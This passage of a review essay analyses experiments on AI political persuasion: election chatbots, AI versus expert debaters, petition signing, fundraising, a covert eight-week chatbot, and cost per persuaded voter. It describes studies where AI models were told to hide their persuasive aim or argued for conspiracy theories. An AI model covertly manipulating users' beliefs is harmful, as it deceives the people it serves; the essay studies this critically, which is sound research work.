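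| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.2 |

These differences are not directly comparable with the British results, because both groups talked with a persuasive AI. If the two AIs were equally effective, a 10-point difference means each moved opinion by 5 points. The design also doubles any demand effect, a change in people's answers caused by guessing what the researchers want. If this moved everyone's answer 1 point towards their AI's candidate, the difference would grow by 2 points.

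The Canadian and Polish experiments are better evidence that facts matter than the British correlation between claims and persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned whether the AI could use facts. Removing facts cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. Removing them may also have made the AI less persuasive in other ways, since a model that has to avoid evidence can sound vague.

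The American effect may be smaller because voters already knew the candidates well. In the journal's peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee notes that opinions of Donald Trump in particular are supposed to be hard to change. The data fit this explanation. The regression, based mostly on people's initial preferences, explains 94% of the variation in final preferences in the United States, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland.

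A smaller experiment in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, produced the largest effects. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who talked with an AI in favour ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked with an AI against. Among 99 strong opponents, an AI in favour raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control group (interval 6.0 to 23.7). But among 209 strong supporters, an AI against the measure lowered support by only 5.6 points. People had probably thought less about this question than about Trump. The groups were small, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

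### Four times as persuasive as an advertisement

Waldron reports that the AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, an effect "roughly four times larger" than that of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. That implies the advertisements had an effect of about 1 point. No participants were randomly assigned to watch an advertisement, so the comparison relies on earlier experiments with different people, candidates and questions. Watching an advertisement also takes much less time than three rounds of discussion.

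The ratio of the AI effect to the advertising effect depends on which AI result is used. The 3.9-point effect comes from conversations about policy with people who opposed the AI's candidate, both of which were associated with larger effects. In the same kind of conversation, the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points, about one and a half times the implied advertising effect. Using half of the 2.9-point difference between the two AIs gives almost the same ratio.

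The American experiment also had no group without a persuasive AI, so a shift credited to one side's AI presumably comes from comparing answers before and after the conversation. People who start near the end of a scale tend to drift towards the middle when they answer again, even if nobody has persuaded them. Lin and colleagues explain a similar drift in the Polish data this way, where some people who had been 100% certain to vote became slightly less certain. Comparing the two AI groups with each other avoids this problem, because random assignment makes the drift about equal in both.

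Another referee doubted that 2 or 3 points on such a scale would matter in an election, since a voter who moves from 100 to 98 still votes the same way. But some participants did change how they said they would vote. The share who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking with the pro-Harris AI than after talking with the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the equivalent difference was 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre. Vargiu and Nai's estimate for political advertising, less than 1 point, also measures vote choice, so it is fairer to compare it with these figures than with the preference scale, although these are again differences between two opposing AIs.

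### AI against people who persuade for a living

Hackenburg and colleagues tested human and AI persuaders in the same experiment. Each participant exchanged typed messages with a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. Both kinds of partner tried to change opinions on the same ten British policy questions. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

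The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and were paid for about eight hours of research. Professional canvassers earned £140 an hour and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The best performers in both groups could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 points more than the canvassers and 8.2 points more than randomly chosen laypeople.

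AI's effect was about 13 points in all of these comparisons, so AI was about 2.7 times as persuasive as a layperson but only about 1.6 times as persuasive as a debater.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI's lead over the coached debaters was 4.1 points. Its lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points in the same analysis, instead of 4.6, because that analysis estimates the AI's effect separately in each study. Only about half of the apparent narrowing from 6.0 to 4.1 therefore came from the debaters' improvement.

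The gap closed when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. The AI normally answered in less than a second, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

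Multiplying the average message length by the average number of turns gives roughly 1,900 words per conversation for the unrestricted AI, 280 for the coached debaters and 350 for the restricted AI. The restricted AI, which wrote about as much as an expert, persuaded about as well as one. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say, rather than from better arguments sentence by sentence.

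Cutting 25 claims made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive, or about 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.30 in the earlier British experiments. Perhaps each further claim adds less once a conversation contains a dozen. Under the restriction, participants also had to wait for replies and enjoyed the conversation less. The experiment can't separate the effect of the delay from that of the shorter messages.

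The interface slowed the humans down too. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and canvassers who normally talk to people had to write. A campaign worker who could paste from a file of good answers might do better. But a campaign has no reason to slow its own chatbot down, so the unrestricted result is more relevant for text chat.

The results could be different for speech, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud and few people would listen to several in a row. The latest version of the paper narrows the claim in its title from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

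### Which comparison answers which question

| AI compared with | AI's lead (pp) | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A chat about a neutral topic | about 13 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| No persuasive conversation | 9.4 | *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* |
| Random laypeople | 8.2 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| The best laypeople from a tournament | 5.6 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
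| Elite debaters | 4.6 | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| A 200-word message by the same model | 2.9 and 3.6 | *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* |
| Coached debaters, with the AI at human speed and length | 0.0 | Hackenburg and colleagues |

For a campaign considering chatbots, the relevant row depends on what it would otherwise do. If it would contact nobody, the first two rows apply. The gain is closer to 6 points per conversation if the chatbot would replace canvassers who text voters, and about 3 if it would replace a good AI-written leaflet. These are immediate effects on people who have the conversation.

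Participants who try to please the researchers will probably do so whether their partner is a human or an AI, so comparing the two persuaders also cancels out most of this demand effect. The effect doesn't cancel when the control group talks about something neutral, so the 13-point figure is more vulnerable to it than the 4.6-point one.

Comparing figures from different studies is risky. A written message moved opinion by 6 to 7 points in the 2025 experiments, and a conversation with a layperson moved it by 4.7 points in the later ones. The studies used different policy questions and different participants, so these figures don't establish that a written message is more persuasive than a conversation with a layperson.

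### Whether the criticism of nudge research applies

Selective publication inflated the results of small nudge studies, but it can hardly have distorted the main results here. In the first of the British studies, GPT-4o's effect of 8.4 points was about 16 times the size needed for statistical significance, and AI's lead over the debaters was about three times the size needed.

The Massachusetts experiment is more prone to overestimation. Its estimate for strong opponents has a standard error of 4.4 points, so the estimate had to be at least about 8.7 points to be significant. If the true effect were 7 points, the significant estimates from experiments of this size would average about 11.7 points. The 14.8-point result is good evidence that the AI had an effect, but it may well be an overestimate.

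All three teams preregistered their main analyses. A referee of the election study worried about the number of outcomes it tested. The published supplement reports significance levels corrected for this, and the effects on candidate preference remain highly significant in all three countries. Another referee wrote that the findings would interest scholars whatever the outcome, so a null result from a trial of this size might also have been published, which is less likely for another small nudge study.

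The three projects are not fully independent, however. Rand is a senior author of both 2025 papers, and Kobi Hackenburg led both sets of British experiments with several of the same colleagues. A flaw in their shared methods could affect more than one result. Kalla and colleagues, a separate team, also found a large effect from one openly persuasive conversation, which partly eases this concern.

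Academic trials of nudges often test a stronger treatment than governments can deliver. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly gave their AI the prompt that had worked best in earlier research and 15 minutes of each person's attention. The AI also argued the positions that the debaters had picked, and both the AI and the debaters would probably have changed opinions less on a randomly chosen issue.

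## Whether changed opinions last and lead to action

The large conversation experiments measured opinions within minutes of the AI's last message. A campaign needs people to still agree with it on polling day, and to vote. Researchers can check whether changed opinions last by asking the same people again weeks or months later, and whether they lead to action by giving people something to sign or pay for.

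### How much of the effect remains

Retention is the share of the immediate effect still present at a later measurement. Both measurements should come from the same people, because those who answer a second survey may have reacted differently to the conversation from those who don't. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* measured retention this way for people who had talked with GPT-4o. One month later, 36% of the effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another, or roughly 3 points on the opinion scale. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

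The longest follow-up comes from the study that compared AI with debaters, canvassers and laypeople. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back, and 2,782 of them (about 69%) rated the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10 months).

| | Immediate effect (pp) | Later effect (pp) | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
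| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| AI's lead over humans | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

At the follow-up, AI still had a detectable effect and the humans didn't, but AI's effect was smaller than the immediate effect of a conversation with a random layperson. The retention figures are also very uncertain. Dividing the ends of each interval by the immediate effect gives a range of 3% to 26% for AI, and anything up to 26% for humans, so we can't conclude from these data that opinions last longer when an AI changes them. The team had not preregistered this follow-up.

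These results don't fit a constant rate of decay. If 39% of an effect survived each month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, rather than the 14% observed. Most of the loss probably happens in the first few weeks, and the rest of the effect fades slowly. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI models and policy questions, but it suggests that a single follow-up is a poor basis for estimating how much of an effect remains at other times.

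A follow-up after two weeks can miss a decline in the effect. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether talking with an AI makes people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the effect after 14 days was 102% of the immediate effect. But the interval for the change between the two measurements runs from a gain of about half the original effect to a loss of about half, so "no detectable decay" does not rule out a large decline.

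Before these studies, the best-known evidence that AI can durably change minds came from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). People talked with GPT-4 Turbo about either a conspiracy theory they believed or an unrelated topic. Talking about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

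In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its screening criteria inconsistently and that problems with the public dataset made some of the published values hard to reproduce. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that, according to the researchers, the findings held in a reanalysis. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The description of the data repeats that the reduction was 20% and that it lasted, though only the first experiment had follow-ups.

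Perhaps a belief about one event is easier to change permanently than an opinion on taxes or immigration, because people keep hearing new arguments about policy in the news. But this is a guess, since the two kinds of study differ in many other ways.

### Demand effects

Demand effects are a particular risk in persuasion experiments, because participants can easily guess what the researchers want. Someone rates a policy, spends ten minutes with a chatbot that defends it, and then sees the same question again. To be helpful, they may move their answer a few points without changing their mind. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because the control group doesn't get the same hint about what the researchers want. Demand effects may partly explain why the covert chatbot tested by Kalla and colleagues moved opinion so much less than their open conversation did.

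*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) cites earlier research in which typical demand effects in economics experiments were between 0.05 and 0.15 standard deviations. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 1 to 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Demand effects of that size could account for all of a 3-point effect but only a modest part of a 13-point one.

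Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, tried to limit the problem by disguising the follow-up. Walter asked 811 Americans how much their government should support Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win), and excluded anyone who chose the middle option (keep support at its current level). In the treatment group, GPT-4o spent up to six minutes trying to move people towards that option. Everyone then described their favourite holiday, as a distraction, before answering the question again. In the treatment group, 33% of people moved towards the middle, compared with 9% in the control group. The average distance from the middle fell by 0.39 points relative to the control group, or about 0.42 standard deviations.

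About a month later, Walter invited the same people to a study that looked unrelated. It used a different researcher account, layout and colour scheme, and mixed the Ukraine question with filler questions on other topics. About 70% of the original participants took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. In a sample of that size, an effect would need to be at least about 0.16 steps to be significant, if answers varied as much as before. So at least roughly 40% of the original effect seems to have lasted the month.

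Participants who drop out can distort a follow-up. Walter checked for this by recalculating the immediate effect among those who came back. It was nearly the same as in the full sample, so the people who returned had not been unusually easy to persuade. The check can't show whether those who didn't return kept their new opinions.

Walter also argues that participants could not have known which answer would please the researcher, since both open-mindedness and standing firm are respectable. This argument is less convincing than the disguised follow-up, because both groups got a strong hint. The chatbot was instructed to say clearly that the moderate position was best, and to end the conversation only once it was clear that the person would choose the middle option. The control chatbot was instructed to confirm people in the views they already had. Since the hints pointed in different directions,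 demand effects may have been larger here than in a typical economics experiment.

### What persistence says about demand

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattentive answers or a wish to please. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained, because a participant would have to remember which side the AI took, and still want to please, most of a year later.

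The argument says much less about the 11 points that disappeared. Suppose the immediate effect consists of real opinion change R and a demand effect D, that D has vanished by the follow-up, and that a share r of the real change survives:

$$R + D = \text{immediate effect}, \qquad r \times R = \text{later effect}$$

We would see an immediate effect of 12.9 points and a later one of 1.9 if all 12.9 points were real and 15% of them lasted, or if only 1.9 points were real and all of them lasted.

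AI's lead over the human persuaders helps a little here. If the demand effect (D) and the share of real opinion change that lasts (r) are the same for both, D cancels out of the lead. The lead fell from 5.6 points to 1.5, so r would be about 27%. In that case real opinion change faded too, and demand can't explain the whole decline.

Taken literally, the same figures imply that the demand effect accounted for 5.8 of AI's 12.9 points. I would not rely on that estimate, because it would fall to 0.6 points if AI's later effect were 3.3 points, the top of its interval, and AI's lead over humans were unchanged.

 

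Answers can also persist without any persuasion, because people who remember what they said last time may repeat it to be consistent. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) passes over this explanation. About 60 people talked with a model that argued from moral duties, and about as many talked with one that argued from consequences. Two weeks later, their moral judgements still differed from their starting point, and the paper infers that they had internalized the arguments instead of merely complying. But two weeks is short enough for people to remember having taken a side, and part of the shift had already faded in the group that heard arguments from duty.

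### From opinions to signatures

Actions are harder to fake than ratings, at least if they require some sacrifice. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. The experiments paired each participant with one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Some participants talked with an AI that tried to get them to sign and had been told not to reveal that aim, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The conversations averaged seven minutes.

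The researchers counted a signature only if the person opened a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment used newer models and prompts designed to get people to act, but it also changed some of the petitions, so the cause of the larger effect is unclear.

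In the first experiment, people also gave 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organization, and they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to let it keep money they had raised instead of switching to another charity. They clicked a button slightly more often to earn donations for it, though that result depended on the child poverty petition.

Demand effects can occur even when the outcome is an action. These people were in a paid study, and they signed minutes after a chatbot had urged them to. But joining a mailing list under your own name is a bigger step to take out of politeness than moving a rating by a few points.

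### Fifteen conditions, then eight

The conversations that changed attitudes most were not consistently the ones that produced the most signatures, so attitude scores were a poor guide to action. Across the 15 conditions in the first experiment (five AI models, each with three kinds of prompt), the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

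Each data point in these correlations is a condition, not a person, so thousands of participants yield only 15 points and 8. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate interval for a correlation r across n conditions:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad SE_z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For the first experiment, z is 0.05 and its standard error is 1/√12, or 0.29. The interval for z runs from −0.52 to 0.62, which converts back to correlations from −0.47 to 0.55. The last row of the table averages the two values of z, weighted by n − 3:

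| Experiment | Conditions | Correlation | 95% interval | Smallest correlation that would be significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Second | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Both combined | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 | 0.44 |

The data rule out a near-perfect correlation between attitudes and signing, but not a fairly useful one of 0.4 or 0.5. Noise also pulls the observed correlation towards zero. With roughly 430 people in each condition of the first experiment, chance could easily shift a condition's signing rate by 2 percentage points. If half of the variation between conditions were noise, for both attitudes and signing, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.25. The statement in the paper's abstract that there was "no evidence of a correlation" is therefore accurate, but the heading that describes attitudes and signing as "uncorrelated"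 is stronger than 23 conditions can support.

Direct comparisons between prompts are better evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. But both raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 points respectively. In the second experiment, signing rose least with the information prompt, by 16.2 points, and most with a prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies, by 23.7 points.

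The pattern was similar for how much people said they had learned. Across the 15 conditions, self-reported learning had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on attitudes (interval 0.65 to 0.96) and −0.15 with the effect on signing (interval −0.62 to 0.39). The intervals don't overlap, even with so few conditions.

A likely reason is that the AI changed the attitudes of some people and led different people to sign. Its effects on attitudes were mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and its effects on signing were mostly among those who had. People who already want to protect trees don't need more facts about them, only a reminder to act, as with vaccinations.

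### Raising money for Save the Children

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI against professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had worked for Save the Children for seven years. Each of 2,888 participants had a text conversation with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI that discussed something neutral, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

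The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus (interval 1.5 to 11.6) and the AI raised them by 21.3 (16.6 to 26.0), or about 15 pence more per person. Slightly more people donated after talking with the AI, and those who donated gave more.

The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is less certain than the difference between the two effects, because both are measured against the same control group of only 341 people. If the AI's lead stayed at 14.7 points, the AI would be about 11 times as effective with the canvassers' true effect at the bottom of its interval, and 2.3 times as effective with it at the top. The task also differed from the canvassers' usual work. Their firm had raised an average of about £36 per donor for the charity, and getting someone to type in a donation from a £1 bonus may take different skills.

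About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. The AI's lead was 1.4 points (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so at most about a third of the original lead probably remained.

This null result doesn't cancel the first result, since the charity keeps the money. The follow-up is also a stricter test than asking people again what they think of Save the Children. Some people may have felt they had already done their share, particularly in the AI group, where people had given more the first time. That would hide a lasting change of attitude.

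### Attitude scores can err in either direction

In the second petition experiment, the AI raised support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations and signing by 19.7 percentage points. Under the normal model, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations adds at most 6 points to the share of people above any cut-off, and a rise of 19.7 points would take a shift of at least 0.50. An attitude survey would have missed most of the AI's effect, because so much of it came from people who already agreed.

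Attitude scores taken on the day of the conversation are more likely to overstate the effect on a vote that is months away. A campaign that gained 13 points in January might have 2 left by November. A campaign that asked people to donate or apply for a postal vote at the end of the conversation would not need the change to last.

Opinions can also change without a visible change in behavior. Walter found no significant effect on whether participants followed a link to contact their representative in Congress, or on how much money they shared with someone who disagreed with them. Neither test was very sensitive, because hardly anyone clicked the link, and the money-sharing game compared AI with human persuaders and a written text but had no group that nobody had tried to persuade.

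Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer case in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. AI models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them, and could shift belief substantially either way. The participants also wrote mock social media posts. Arguing against a theory had a large effect on those posts, but arguing for one had little. A study that measured only belief would therefore have overestimated how far the AI's misinformation was likely to spread.

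## From paid conversations to everyday use

Participants in the large persuasion experiments had signed up for a study and were paid to sit through a conversation. Outside a study, a persuader first has to find someone willing to listen. An AI's effect on a population depends on how many people it reaches and how much it persuades each of them, but a survey experiment measures only how much it persuades people it has already reached.

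### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

Kalla and colleagues came closest to testing persuasion in everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. In the covert group, the chatbot argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing that it was doing so. The control group had an ordinary chatbot. The third group also had an ordinary chatbot, followed by one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

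The open conversation was about 11 times as effective as the covert chatbot in standard deviations (0.36 against 0.034) and 21 times in percentage points (21 against 1). The covert chatbot's two figures are consistent, since 0.034 standard deviations adds at most 1.4 points under the normal model, so the mismatch between the ratios comes from the open conversation's figures. The ratio of 21 is also imprecise, because any effect between 0.5 and 1.5 points rounds to 1, and the true ratio could be as low as 14 or as high as 43.

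The sample size gives a rough idea of how precise the covert estimate is. With equal groups of about 1,050 people and no adjustment for their initial attitudes, the standard error would be

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{1050} + \frac{1}{1050}} \approx 0.044$$

and the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for initial attitudes would narrow it, and dropouts would widen it. On these assumptions the effect could be zero, but it is unlikely to be more than a third of the effect of the open conversation. An effect of 0.12 would still be about 3 points on an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25, which a campaign would be glad to have.

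### Rare exposure or weak persuasion

An average of 0.034 could mean that covert arguments hardly persuade anyone, or that hardly anyone met them. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy. If the covert chatbot had no effect on people who never raised the topic, dividing the average effect by the share who did raise it gives the effect on those people:

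| Share of users who raised the topic | Effect on them if the average is 0.034 | Effect on them if the average is 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 | 2.40 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 1.20 |
| 33% | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The covert arguments worked about as well as an open conversation if one user in ten raised the topic, but about a tenth as well if every user did. If more than a third raised it, covert argument was weaker than open argument even at the top of the rough interval.

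Chat logs can help researchers separate the two explanations by letting them compare people who raised the topic in the covert group with people who raised it in the control group. The covert and ordinary chatbots behave alike until the topic first comes up, so the treatment can't influence who raises it. Comparing people within the covert group who did and didn't raise the topic wouldn't work, because people who ask a chatbot about economic policy are unusual in other ways. Limiting the comparison to people who raised the topic reduces statistical power. If one user in ten raised it, each group would contain about 105 such people, and the comparison would have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect were about 0.39 standard deviations or larger.

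Whether exposure was rare or the arguments were weak matters mostly for other topics. If exposure was rare, a covert chatbot could have a much larger effect on a subject people bring up every day, but more exposure would add less if the arguments were weak. There is some reason to expect weaker arguments, because a chatbot that slips an argument into the answer to another question has little room for it, and AI's advantage over expert debaters seems to come from how much it can say. Changes in opinion also fade, so arguments from the first week may have lost most of their effect by the eighth.

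### What it costs to start a conversation

A campaign that prefers open conversations has to attract people to them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of doing so. In one survey experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. In a second experiment, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and covered three policies, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds did at least as well as the chatbot.

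The team then priced several ways of reaching people. They bought advertisements on Meta inviting people to talk with the chatbot, first for nothing and then for a $1 reward, and calculated the cost of hiring participants through Prolific. For comparison, they estimated the cost of showing people a video advertisement on YouTube:

| Way of reaching people | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded person |
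|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 reward, through Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

According to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), the published version of the paper puts the cost of using chatbots at $48 to $75 per persuaded person. A "persuaded person" here is one more supporter of a tuition policy about a month later, which is very different from an extra vote for a candidate.

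The chatbot's advantage comes entirely from the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advertisement's survey effect would survive in the real world. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The team used the lowest answer for advertisements but assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. At the median, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded person. The price per view matters just as much. The $50 per 1,000 views came from practitioners' experience of the 2024 election, whereas Google's data suggested $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices, advertisements would cost between $5 and $16 per persuaded person even if they kept only 1% of their effect.

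Advertisements probably lose more of their effect than conversations do. The participants had to watch the video closely, while someone typing replies to a chatbot is already giving it some attention. But the chatbot must lose some of its effect too, because when the researchers read the transcripts, they found the Prolific participants more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came through Meta. If both methods lost the same share of their effect, advertisements would be roughly 50 to 70 times cheaper.

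The estimate also used models from 2024 and early 2025. Chen and colleagues tested seven newer models in a 2026 benchmark with 19,145 participants and found that the AI outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Doubling the effect of a conversation would halve its cost per persuaded person, which still wouldn't offset a fifty-fold difference.

### Seventy-three conversations

A much-repeated figure comes from the same Meta campaign. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. In the original paper, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered $1. Of these, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot, and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two.

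People scroll past most online advertisements whatever they offer, so this response rate doesn't show that the other 99% would refuse to discuss politics with an AI, or even that they read the offer. It is quite informative, though, about what a campaign could achieve by advertising. Showing the same advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, with a 5-point effect, 57,000 additional supporters, or 0.04% of the people who saw it. Chen and colleagues think even this may be too high, because a university ran the advertisement and people respond more readily to universities. Prolific is cheaper per conversation but has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 additional supporters.

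Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections tried text messages instead. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to an AI chatbot and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. But CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the texts as a way to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them, so a low reply rate is weak evidence of how persuasive the texts were.

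### AI on the telephone

An AI that phones people starts the conversation itself. In a 2026 experiment published in PNAS, researchers at Brigham Young University and Purdue University had an AI phone about 4,300 American adults and argue with them about either defence spending or aid to the poor. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes the procedure. Software transcribed what the person said, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and one of 14 synthetic voices read it out. The AI asked for the person's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. The calls lasted two to three minutes. On average, people's answers moved towards the AI's position, and they moved further on defence than on aid.

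The experiment was mainly about gender. Studies of human persuaders had found that men and women differ in how persuasive they are, but they also tend to argue differently. According to *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's own summary, the experiment kept the style of argument constant by giving every AI caller the same prompt and randomly varying the voice. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall. The summary also describes "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. The newspaper report calls this a small effect from an exploratory subgroup analysis that needs further testing. Until someone repeats the test, the newspaper's description is safer to rely on, because splitting a sample by voice, topic and position can easily produce differences by chance.

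This result eases one doubt about the British experiments, which tested only typed conversations. An AI can evidently change people's answers in a short spoken exchange, without long written replies full of facts. But the study didn't compare the AI with a human caller, so AI's lead over human persuaders may still be smaller in speech than in text.

The calls also don't show what would happen if a campaign phoned strangers. The participants had agreed to take part and knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, although it didn't say so during the call. A stranger can hang up as soon as politics comes up. A field trial would have to include everyone on the call list, even those who never answered, just as canvassing trials include households where nobody opened the door.

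### Warnings, training and rival messages

Most persuasion experiments leave out things that might protect people in ordinary life. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested one of these, disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade, on British Prolific users in July 2026 and found that it reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect. The team preregistered the design and chose a sample large enough to almost certainly detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

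Knowing that the persuader is a machine may not make people much harder to persuade. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot introduced itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human. Its effect differed between the two groups by 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033, compared with a total effect of 0.363. So a label reading only "you are talking to an AI" would probably do little to protect people, at least on a subject like immigration.

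The finding about intent makes the covert experiment's result more puzzling. If people resist more when they know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them, a chatbot whose purpose is hidden should have an advantage, but the covert one did far worse. Rare exposure, or arguments too brief to be effective, therefore seems a more likely explanation than concealment itself weakening persuasion.

Training is another possible defence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that simple instruction about AI made people less susceptible. Training and warning labels may both have smaller effects in everyday use, for the same reasons nudges did. People in an experiment read a warning once, just before the conversation it applies to, but a chatbot user might see it every day and stop noticing it. Warning labels are also information nudges,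 a category whose average effect fell to about zero after correction for publication bias, though that average is weak evidence about any particular label.

In an election, a voter who hears from one side's chatbot will usually hear from the other side as well. In the nearest evidence we have, Costello and colleagues had AI models promote conspiracy theories (though one powerful model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request) and found that a later correction could reverse the effect. That is a best case, because the correction came soon afterwards in the same study, and in real life many people would never see it. Opposing political arguments also differ from corrections, because both sides may have good evidence. If the two sides' chatbots were equally effective, their effects might largely cancel out among voters who heard both, and the side that reached more people would gain.

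### The search for effects outside experiments

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is even harder. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that it would be very hard to get people to even engage with these chatbots outside an experiment.

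Tadepalli goes further, arguing that the effects found in studies do not carry over to the real world at all. He points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet they lost badly, and the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

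The election results are weak evidence on this question. The large effects in experiments came from conversations, so AI-generated advertisements may not have similar effects. Even if AI had gained a candidate half a point, a four-point polling error with several possible causes would have hidden it. One national election has very little statistical power to detect an effect of plausible size. The results do count against the more alarming predictions, because a 10-point effect on most voters would have been hard to miss.

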